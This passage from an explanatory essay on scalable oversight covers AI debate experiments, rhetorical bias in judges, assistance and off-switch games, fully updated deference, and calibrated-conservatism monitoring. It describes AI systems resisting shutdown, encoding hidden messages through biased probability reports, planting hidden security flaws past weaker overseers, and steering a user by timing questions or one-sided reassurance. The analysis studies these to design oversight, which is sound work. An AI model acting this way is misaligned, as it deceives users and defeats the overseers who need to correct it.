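In the main debate experiment, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% ($p = 0.028$), while under consultancy it went from 51.3% to 48.8%. The gain under debate overstates what participants learned, because they started below 50% and random guessing the second time would have raised their accuracy by nearly nine points. Final accuracy is a fairer comparison, and it still favours debate by about nine points. But participants were wrong 42% of the time after reading a debate, which is a lot of error for a training signal.

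Across the debate and group-discussion experiments, participants were right 61% of the time overall, but 74% of the time when their confidence was at least 75 out of 100. Developers could therefore train only on confident judgements, although this would exclude many of the hardest questions.

The results for AI judges were mixed. When the researchers did not first give them a mistaken belief, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though this could have been chance, and Gemma 3, a small open model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Larger models could probably get many of the facts right without debate, so it could do little except change their correct answers to wrong ones. Small models may have been unable to evaluate the debates.

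This is compatible with the Google DeepMind result. Carro and colleagues tested whether a debate improves a judge's verdict on a fixed question, while Kenton and colleagues tested whether verdicts stay informative when a model is training to win them. A critic could improve a judge's accuracy only a little at first and still keep that accuracy from collapsing later.

### Combining several judges

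Irving and colleagues suggested in 2018 that a majority vote might correct for individual judges who believe what they want to hear. If three judges are each right 57.6% of the time and make independent mistakes, a majority of them will be right

$$p^2(3-2p) = 0.576^2 \times 1.848 \approx 61\%$$

of the time. Voting makes matters worse when the typical judge is more often wrong than right. At the 41.3% accuracy that participants had before the debate, a majority of three would be right only 37% of the time.

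Carro and colleagues found similar gains by regrouping the individual answers they had already collected. The accuracy of simple majority votes rose from 43.1% before the debate to 62.5% after it. When they weighted each vote by the judge's confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%, the highest figure for human judges in the study. Under weighted voting, one judge who is 90% confident outvotes two who are each 40% confident. This was a reanalysis, so confirming how well group voting works would require a new experiment.

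Discussion among the participants after the debate did not improve accuracy, which was 63.0% before it and 62.2% after. Voting also did little to improve the accuracy of panels of AI judges made from one model, and increasing their size from three to seven brought no significant improvement. When such panels discussed a question, judges in the minority often switched to the majority view, and they did so more often when they were right than when they were wrong. Discussion did help when a panel's seven judges were drawn at random from five models, raising accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3%. However, these judges also had different personas, so it is unclear which kind of diversity helped.

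As with the helpers who checked Alice's report, voting can't correct a mistake that all the judges share, such as being impressed by long critiques.

### Rhetoric that moves verdicts

Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, measured how much presentation can sway human judges. Using four detective stories with known culprits, they had AI debaters accuse either the culprit or an innocent suspect. They then rewrote one side's arguments in one of four ways: emphasising a favourable point early, adding logical fallacies, using technical jargon, or making the speeches longer. They applied each technique to the correct side in some debates and to the incorrect side in others. Each of the 369 participants judged one debate.

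The changes moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the altered side, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.9 to 14.2. In an otherwise even debate, the altered side would win about 59% of the time. The estimates for the four techniques ranged from 7.1 to 11.1 points, but none was individually statistically significant, so the study doesn't show which of them work.

Before the experiment, Liu and colleagues tested each altered debate on six language models, and rewrote it unless at least one model moved towards the altered side and none moved away. The 8.6 points therefore reflect rhetoric already selected for swaying models, and ordinary jargon or padding might have a smaller effect. But debate training also selects arguments that sway a judge, over many more attempts, so the screening arguably makes the experiment more realistic.

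Participants who correctly identified which side had been altered chose that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else. Those who explained their verdicts with physical evidence, rather than matters such as motive, were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for others who gave explanations. Instructions to look for physical evidence might make verdicts more accurate, but it may be that more careful readers were more likely to mention such evidence.

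Judges were also right more often when the side accusing the culprit spoke first (63%) than when it spoke second (41%). Speaking order may explain the difference, but the culprit's accuser always spoke first in two of the four stories and second in the other two. With so few stories, the innocent suspects in the second pair may just have looked guiltier. In earlier work, Carro and colleagues found that judges favoured the second speaker instead.

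### Truth and presentation can both pay

Debate can improve people's judgement on average and still reward presentation. Suppose the debater with the right answer wins 58% of plain debates, and rhetoric shifts the result by 9 points. These figures are close to those from the two human studies, although the studies used different tasks and the effects might not add up.

| Who uses rhetoric | Chance that the right answer wins |
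|---|---|
| Neither side | 58% |
| Only the side that is right | 67% |
| Only the side that is wrong | 49% |
| Both sides | 58% |

Being right and using rhetoric each help a debater win more often, whatever its opponent does, so training is likely to teach both. If rhetorical techniques work equally well for each side, they cancel out, and the judge is right as often as before. But the system may still use the techniques it learned when it answers users who have no opposing debater to warn them.

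Persuasive techniques don't cancel out if they work better for one role than the other. This happened when critics could write as much as they liked, and it could happen whenever false answers are easier to make attractive than true ones. Word limits and simultaneous speeches can remove some advantages of length and position. Developers would also need to keep testing judges on questions with known answers, because a debater's win rate doesn't show whether the debater is winning through evidence or style.

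### Questions without a known answer

Almost all these experiments used questions with known answers, on topics such as mathematics, computer programs, detective stories and scientific facts. Researchers need known answers to tell whether a judge is right, but debate would be most valuable for questions that lack them. Kenton and colleagues warn that on subjective questions, a judge may find it much harder to tell sound reasoning from flattering or merely plausible arguments. Irving and colleagues noted at the start that someone could believe debate works for telling cats from dogs and still doubt it works for complex moral questions.

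Few studies of debate use subjective questions. Carro and colleagues cite their own 2025 study, which found that AI debaters were more persuasive when they argued for positions that matched their own beliefs. If so, a debate between two copies of a model may favour the model's existing beliefs, and a subjective question has no correct answer to reveal the bias.

The prime-counting debate worked because the dispute ended at the number 57, which anyone could check. Parts of the dispute about Alice's diet would also end at something checkable, such as the name on a blood test. But the debaters may agree on every fact and still disagree about whether enjoying her food is worth a slightly higher risk of heart disease. Splitting that question further doesn't produce a step the judge can check. The judge can only say how they would weigh the two, or guess how Alice would, and a debater might change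 either answer using only true statements.

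## Whether oversight can keep up with a changing person

Unlike Alice, labellers have to guess how she would weigh her food against the health of her heart, and an AI judge trained on their verdicts will reproduce their guesses. Debate and other kinds of help can give labellers and AI judges better information about the risk, but even a well-informed judgement may be out of date or differ from Alice's own.

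### Informed, current and her own

Suppose Alice orders a burger in June, and the assistant could rely on any of four judgements about whether to refuse.

| Judgement | Well informed? | Current in June? | Alice's own? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A labeller's in January, after a debate about the medical evidence | Yes | No | No |
| Alice's in January, after a long talk with her cardiologist | Yes | Only if she hasn't changed | Yes |
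| Alice's in June, based on another patient's blood test | No | Yes | Yes |
| Alice's in June, after months of soothing | Yes | Yes | Doubtful |

Scalable oversight mostly tries to make judgements better informed. Suppose it worked perfectly in January, and developers built an AI judge that reproduces every verdict a fully informed Alice gave that month. If she changes her mind in March, the judge will be wrong in June, but a test made from January's verdicts won't reveal the problem because the judge will still score 100%. Better oversight in January wouldn't have prevented this, since the judge already matched her informed views at the time. An assistant trained on the judge's verdicts would produce the kind of lock-in that Carroll and colleagues describe, even though none of Alice's original judgements was careless.

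Paid raters, developers and users are suited to making different judgements. A rater with AI help can check whether a blood test has the right name on it. Developers decide what raters look for and how long a verdict stays in use. Only Alice can report that she has changed her mind, but she may know little cardiology, and the assistant has had months to influence her.

### Learning from the person being helped

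An assistant could treat Alice's preferences as something it still has to find out. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe this as a game, which researchers now usually call an assistance game. A person and a robot both receive the reward

$$R(s, a^H, a^R; \theta),$$

where $s$ is the state of the world, $a^H$ and $a^R$ are their actions, and $\theta$ describes what the person wants. The person knows $\theta$. The robot starts with a probability for each possible value and updates these as it watches the person. Its aim is always to do well by the person's reward, so a robot that sees someone make coffee every morning learns to bring them coffee, and doesn't come to want coffee itself.

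Because the person and the robot share a reward, she has a reason to teach it her preferences. In one example, she makes two items, each a staple or a paperclip, and then the robot makes 90 staples, 90 paperclips, or 50 of each. A staple is worth 0.51 to her and a paperclip 0.49. Working alone, she would make two staples, worth 1.02. A robot that began with no idea of her preferences and took that choice at face value would make 90 staples, worth 45.9. If she makes one of each instead, her own items are worth 0.02 less, but the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50.

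Most early experiments had about ten possible goals or fewer. *AssistanceZero* (2025) extended the approach to an environment with about $10^{400}$ possible goals. But the 2016 definition calls $\theta$ "static", so a robot that follows it represents uncertainty about what the person wants but treats those wants as fixed.

### A reason to accept correction

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) used the same idea in *The Off-Switch Game* to study whether a robot would let a person stop it. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose an action and wait. If it waits, the person either allows the action or switches the robot off. The action is worth $U$ to the person, an amount the robot doesn't know, and switching off is worth 0. If the person switches the robot off exactly when $U$ is negative, waiting is never worse than acting, and it is better if the robot thinks $U$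 could be either positive or negative.

*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) works through Stuart Russell's example of an assistant that might book its user an expensive hotel. By the assistant's estimate, the booking is equally likely to be worth anything from −40 to 60 to the user, so booking without asking is worth 10 on average. If the assistant asks first, there is a 60% chance that the user accepts, and an accepted booking is worth 30 on average, so asking is worth 18. Asking is worth 8 more because the user rejects the other 40% of possible bookings, which are worth −20 on average.

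The gain from asking shrinks as the assistant becomes more confident. If it thinks the booking is worth between −10 and 90, booking without asking is worth 40 on average and asking first is worth 40.5. Neth calculates that if the user's answer is wrong more than about 1.2% of the time, the assistant does better by booking without asking. The answer could be wrong because the user is lying or deceiving herself, or because the assistant mishears her.

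Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept that a robot should sometimes overrule people. A self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, for example, shouldn't let the toddler switch it off. But an overconfident assistant may treat Alice like the toddler. Making it permanently unsure isn't a good solution, because Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also show that a robot with more doubt than the evidence warrants is less useful to its user.

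The basic game also assumes that the person knows as much as the robot. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) drops this assumption and finds that an AI with private information sometimes avoids shutdown when the two follow their best joint strategy, even if the person is perfectly rational. Letting them exchange a limited amount of information can make the AI defer to the person less.

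### When the assistant is too sure

If an AI defers to people only because it is uncertain what they want, it will stop deferring once it has learned enough. *Problem of fully updated deference*, an article on the AI alignment website Arbital, argues that the AI could have a reason to resist shutdown much earlier, while it is still uncertain. It would have one if it expected to do better by avoiding shutdown, studying people until it had learned all it could, and then acting on its conclusions. Doubts that no evidence could settle wouldn't remove this reason, because the AI would average over the possibilities and act on the average.

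An AI that has correctly learned what people want doesn't need to defer to them, as a defender of assistance games can point out. But an AI can also become certain of something false if its starting assumptions leave out the truth, and assuming that preferences are static can cause this. Suppose an assistant assumes that Alice's preferences are fixed and watches her choose salad from January to May. It may become almost certain that she wants salad and dismiss her burger order in June as a mistake.

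An assistant doesn't have to resist correction for this to happen. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, analyse a person and a robot taking turns to build one of two block shapes. At one point, the person's shape requires a block at the side of a small tower. The other shape needs one at the side and one on top, in either order. The robot assumes that the person acts as if building alone, so a block at the side is twice as likely under the person's true goal. If the robot gave that goal a probability of $b$ beforehand, it now gives it

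$$\frac{2b}{1+b}.$$

With $b = 0.3$, the result is only 46%, so the robot finishes the wrong shape. Whenever the robot starts out more than two-thirds sure of the wrong goal, the person cannot stop it in that turn.

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac address this by having the robot assume that the person chooses actions partly to be understood. Someone who wanted the other shape would then put a block on top, so a block at the side identifies the goal. This works for a limited class of games in which one action can reveal what the person wants. The approach also suggests that an assistant should give more weight to Alice's order if she knows that it is watching for signs that she has changed her mind.

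### Asking again when preferences can change

An example with invented numbers shows how the possibility of change affects the decision to ask. Suppose Alice has told her assistant to order her a salad, and each month there is a 5% chance that her preference flips, in either direction. Ordering is worth 10 if she still wants the salad and -10 if she doesn't, and doing nothing is worth 0. Asking subtracts 1, and she answers truthfully.

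If $p$ is the chance that she still wants the salad, ordering without asking is worth $10p - 10(1-p) = 20p - 10$. Asking first is worth $10p - 1$, because the assistant orders only if she says yes, so asking is better when $p$ is below 90%. After $n$ months without an answer, $p = (1 + 0.9^n)/2$.

| Months since her last answer | Chance she still wants it | Value of ordering | Value of asking first |
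|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95.0% | 9.00 | 8.50 |
| 2 | 90.5% | 8.10 | 8.05 |
| 3 | 86.5% | 7.29 | 7.65 |
| 12 | 64.1% | 2.82 | 5.41 |

The assistant should ask in the third month. If Alice says no, it should stop ordering and ask again three months later, when there is a 13.5% chance that she has changed back. This calculation counts only an answer's benefit in the current month. An answer is also useful in later months, so an assistant that planned ahead would ask every two months.

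An assistant that assumes static preferences asks only once and then expects a gain of 10 every month. But in the long run Alice wants the salad only half the time, so the assistant's gains and losses average 0. If it asked every three months, it would average about 4.2. A real assistant would also hear complaints, but if it treats them as noise, it will be slow to learn from them.

Because people's preferences change, even thorough evidence from last year leaves an assistant with some doubt about what its user wants today. The assistant therefore has a lasting reason to consult its user, which partly answers the objection about full updating. But it could resolve the doubt by watching Alice instead of asking her, and it could reduce the doubt by making her preferences more predictable.

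In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) study an assistant helping a person whose preference can change every round. The person sees the current preference and acts, and the assistant responds to the action without seeing the preference. The paper proves that the two can efficiently learn to achieve about 63% of the reward that the best fixed pair of strategies would have earned, minus a shortfall per round that shrinks towards zero. No efficient method can guarantee a higher percentage unless a widely held conjecture in complexity theory is false.

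Ananthakrishnan and colleagues' guarantee requires the whole sequence of preferences to be settled before the game starts. Alice's preferences may change any number of times, but not in response to the assistant. The guarantee fails if an adversary picks each new preference after seeing how the two have played. With three possible preferences and only two signals for the person to send, the adversary can limit them to succeeding in half the rounds on average, while some fixed code would have succeeded in at least two-thirds. The guarantee also doesn't cover an assistant that influences Alice's preferences, though it needn't do this badly, because she isn't an adversary.

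### What repeated asking costs

In the salad example, the best time to ask depends heavily on the penalty assigned to each question. If the penalty is 3 instead of 1, the assistant should wait until the ninth month. If it is 5 or more, the assistant should never ask. An assistant that tracked 200 preferences and checked each one every three months would ask about 67 questions a month, or more than two a day. Alice would soon find each question more annoying than the last.

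She would probably also answer less carefully. If a share $\varepsilon$ of her answers are wrong, asking is worthwhile only when $p$ falls below $0.9 - \varepsilon$. With 5% wrong answers, the assistant should wait until the fourth month to ask, and with 10%, until the fifth. Asking more often could therefore leave it with worse information. Her answers could also arrive too late to use, such as a reply at three o'clock to a question about lunch.

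Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, study a similar problem when people check an AI's claims. Each extra check makes a false claim less likely to pass but gives a true claim another chance to fail, because the AI may answer poorly or the person may make a mistake. If both do their part in 97% of rounds, the guaranteed minimum chance of accepting a true claim is 74% after ten rounds and 54% after twenty. A tired reviewer may also have to stop before collecting enough evidence.

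Asking about a preference can also change it, a possibility Neth raises but sets aside. Suppose each question about Alice's diet has a 5% chance of leading her to give it up. Asked every three months for two years, the questions alone would have a 34% chance of ending the diet.

An assistant that benefits from a particular answer can make that answer much more likely by choosing when to ask. Suppose Alice is hungry at lunch and has a 20% chance of agreeing to drop her diet each time the assistant asks. If it asks at lunch on up to five days, stopping as soon as she agrees, it has a 67% chance of succeeding. Each question would seem to respect her wishes. Developers could prevent this by scheduling the questions in advance and having the assistant ask as often after a "yes" as after a "no". Zhang and colleagues use a similar precaution because an AI's answers can influence what people ask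 next. Their guarantee still holds if each round has a probability, fixed beforehand, of including a standard check, such as one chosen at random.

### Honest arguments with a second message

Alice may want to read the evidence before she answers, and the way an AI presents it can influence her. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) analyses this danger in a mathematical model of debate. In the paper's example, a debater correctly argues that a bridge is unsafe. It could win with several kinds of evidence, and it chooses the kind that hints at neglected maintenance. The judge reaches the right verdict but also comes to suspect the maintenance crew, whose conduct nobody has debated.

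In the model, the debater reports a probability at each step, and its opponent can challenge reports that are too inaccurate. The debater raises every report slightly to convey one hidden message and lowers every report slightly to convey the other. If the shift is small enough, its chance of winning barely changes. But the information in the record grows at least in proportion to

$$\Delta^2 T,$$

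up to a limit, where $\Delta$ is the size of the shift and $T$ is the number of steps. Halving the shift means that the message takes about four times as many steps to come through.

The result is theoretical and has not been tested with AI systems or people. The shifts that the theorem proves safe for the debater are smaller than 1 in 2,400, so this particular code would need a debate with something like millions of steps. Choosing which facts to mention in an ordinary conversation could convey far more at each step. The theorem measures how much information the record contains, but a reader might not notice or believe the hint.

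A debate about Alice's diet gives debaters many opportunities for this kind of selection. The debater who argues for stopping could rely on her blood tests, or could add accurate accounts of patients who were miserable on similar diets. Either argument might win, but the accounts may also make Alice want to stop. If the assistant then asks what she wants, her answer will be well informed and current, but the debater will have partly shaped it.

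Holland and colleagues propose letting the opponent challenge a consistent bias across many reports, even when each report is accurate enough by itself. Checking 100 reports together can reveal a bias one-tenth the size of the smallest one detectable in a single report. The judge must do more work, and the rule limits only messages sent through this kind of bias. The rule also requires an unbiased figure to compare each report with, and no such figure exists for how many unhappy dieters Alice should hear about.

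### Adjusting caution after mistakes

Asking before every action is impractical, so an overseer might instead adjust how much freedom an AI has according to how its actions turn out. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, propose a way to do this. An AI agent suggests several actions and gives each a score $U(a)$. One option, $a_0$, is a cautious fallback such as doing nothing. Several weaker overseers also score every action, with $q_i(a)$ as the score from overseer $i$. The system then picks the action with the highest value of

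$$U(a) - \lambda \sum_i \big|q_i(a) - q_i(a_0)\big|.$$

The penalty is large when the overseers see a big difference between an action and the fallback, and $\lambda$ sets the level of caution. After each action, the system updates it:

$$\lambda_{t+1} = \lambda_t + \eta(\ell_t - \alpha).$$

Here $\ell_t$ is 1 if the action did harm and 0 if it didn't, $\alpha$ is the rate of harm the developers will tolerate, and $\eta$ sets how fast $\lambda$ adjusts. With $\alpha = 5\%$ and $\eta = 0.3$, a harmful action raises $\lambda$ by 0.285 and a harmless one lowers it by 0.015. Undoing the effect of one harmful action takes 19 harmless ones, so $\lambda$ stays level when one action in 20 does harm.

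Overman and Bayati prove that after $t+1$ actions, the average rate of harm is at most

$$\alpha + \frac{(\bar\lambda - \lambda_0)/\eta + 1}{t+1},$$

where $\lambda_0$ is the starting level of caution and $\bar\lambda$ is the level at which the system always chooses the fallback. If $\lambda_0 = 0$ and $\bar\lambda = 3$, the limit is 16% after 100 actions and 6.1% after 1,000. It holds for any sequence of situations, even one that an adversary chose, so a sudden change in Alice wouldn't invalidate it.

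Researchers tested the method on 300 real software problems. A Claude Sonnet 4.6 agent wrote three solutions to each, and in about half the cases the researchers told it to hide a security flaw in the most thorough one. Ten instances of a weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5, acted as overseers. The method met its target of 5%, with planted flaws in 5.0% of the chosen solutions, compared with 55% without oversight. But most of the agent's useful work was lost, since only 14.3% of the chosen solutions worked, compared with 29.0% without oversight and 12.0% for always choosing the fallback.

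The proof assumes that the fallback never does harm, that the overseers always see some difference between it and the other options, and that the system learns after each action whether it did harm. The researchers knew where the flaws were in the software test, but harm from a diet may take years to appear. Overman and Bayati show that a delay of up to $D$ actions adds $D/(t+1)$ to the limit after $t$ actions, so a delay of 500 conversations adds about 50 percentage points after 1,000. They also warn that the method is poorly suited to very rare catastrophes, because it controls an average.

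For Alice, the main difficulty is deciding what counts as harm. If the system relies on her current reports, soothing her will count as harmless once it has worked, and $\lambda$ will fall. If it relies on a judge trained on her views in January, every burger will count as harm, whatever she has since decided. The guarantee holds in both cases. There may also be no harmless fallback, since refusing the burger frustrates Alice now and ordering it breaks the promise she asked for in January. The penalty can also discourage good actions, because it applies whenever the overseers think an action is much better or much worse than the fallback.

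### What each method can decide for Alice

Suppose Alice orders the burger in June, explains that her test results are good, and asks the assistant to forget her old instruction. The methods could help with different parts of the decision.

| Method | What it can decide | What it cannot decide |
|---|---|---|
| AI helpers or debate | Whether the blood test is hers, and what the evidence implies about her risk | How much risk a burger is worth to her |
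| An assistance game that allows for change | Whether her order is good enough evidence of a change, or the assistant should ask | Whether her answer reflects a lasting change, a passing temptation or earlier soothing |
| Calibrated conservatism | How cautious to be, given how often past actions did harm | Whose standard defines harm |
| Questions at times fixed in advance | Whether she gives the same answer when she isn't hungry | Which answer should count if she gives different ones |

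Someone should check the blood test, and the assistant should correct any mistake, before it asks Alice whether she still wants the instruction. A short question is better than a long argument for either answer because it leaves less room for selective evidence.

The assistant also shouldn't be the only one to judge whether it has influenced Alice. If she agrees, a paid rater with AI help could read her earlier conversations with the assistant and look for months of one-sided reassurance. The rater wouldn't need to know whether burgers are worth the risk to her. If the rater finds such reassurance, Alice should hear about it before she answers. She may be angry and go back to her diet, or say she is happier now and order the burger anyway.
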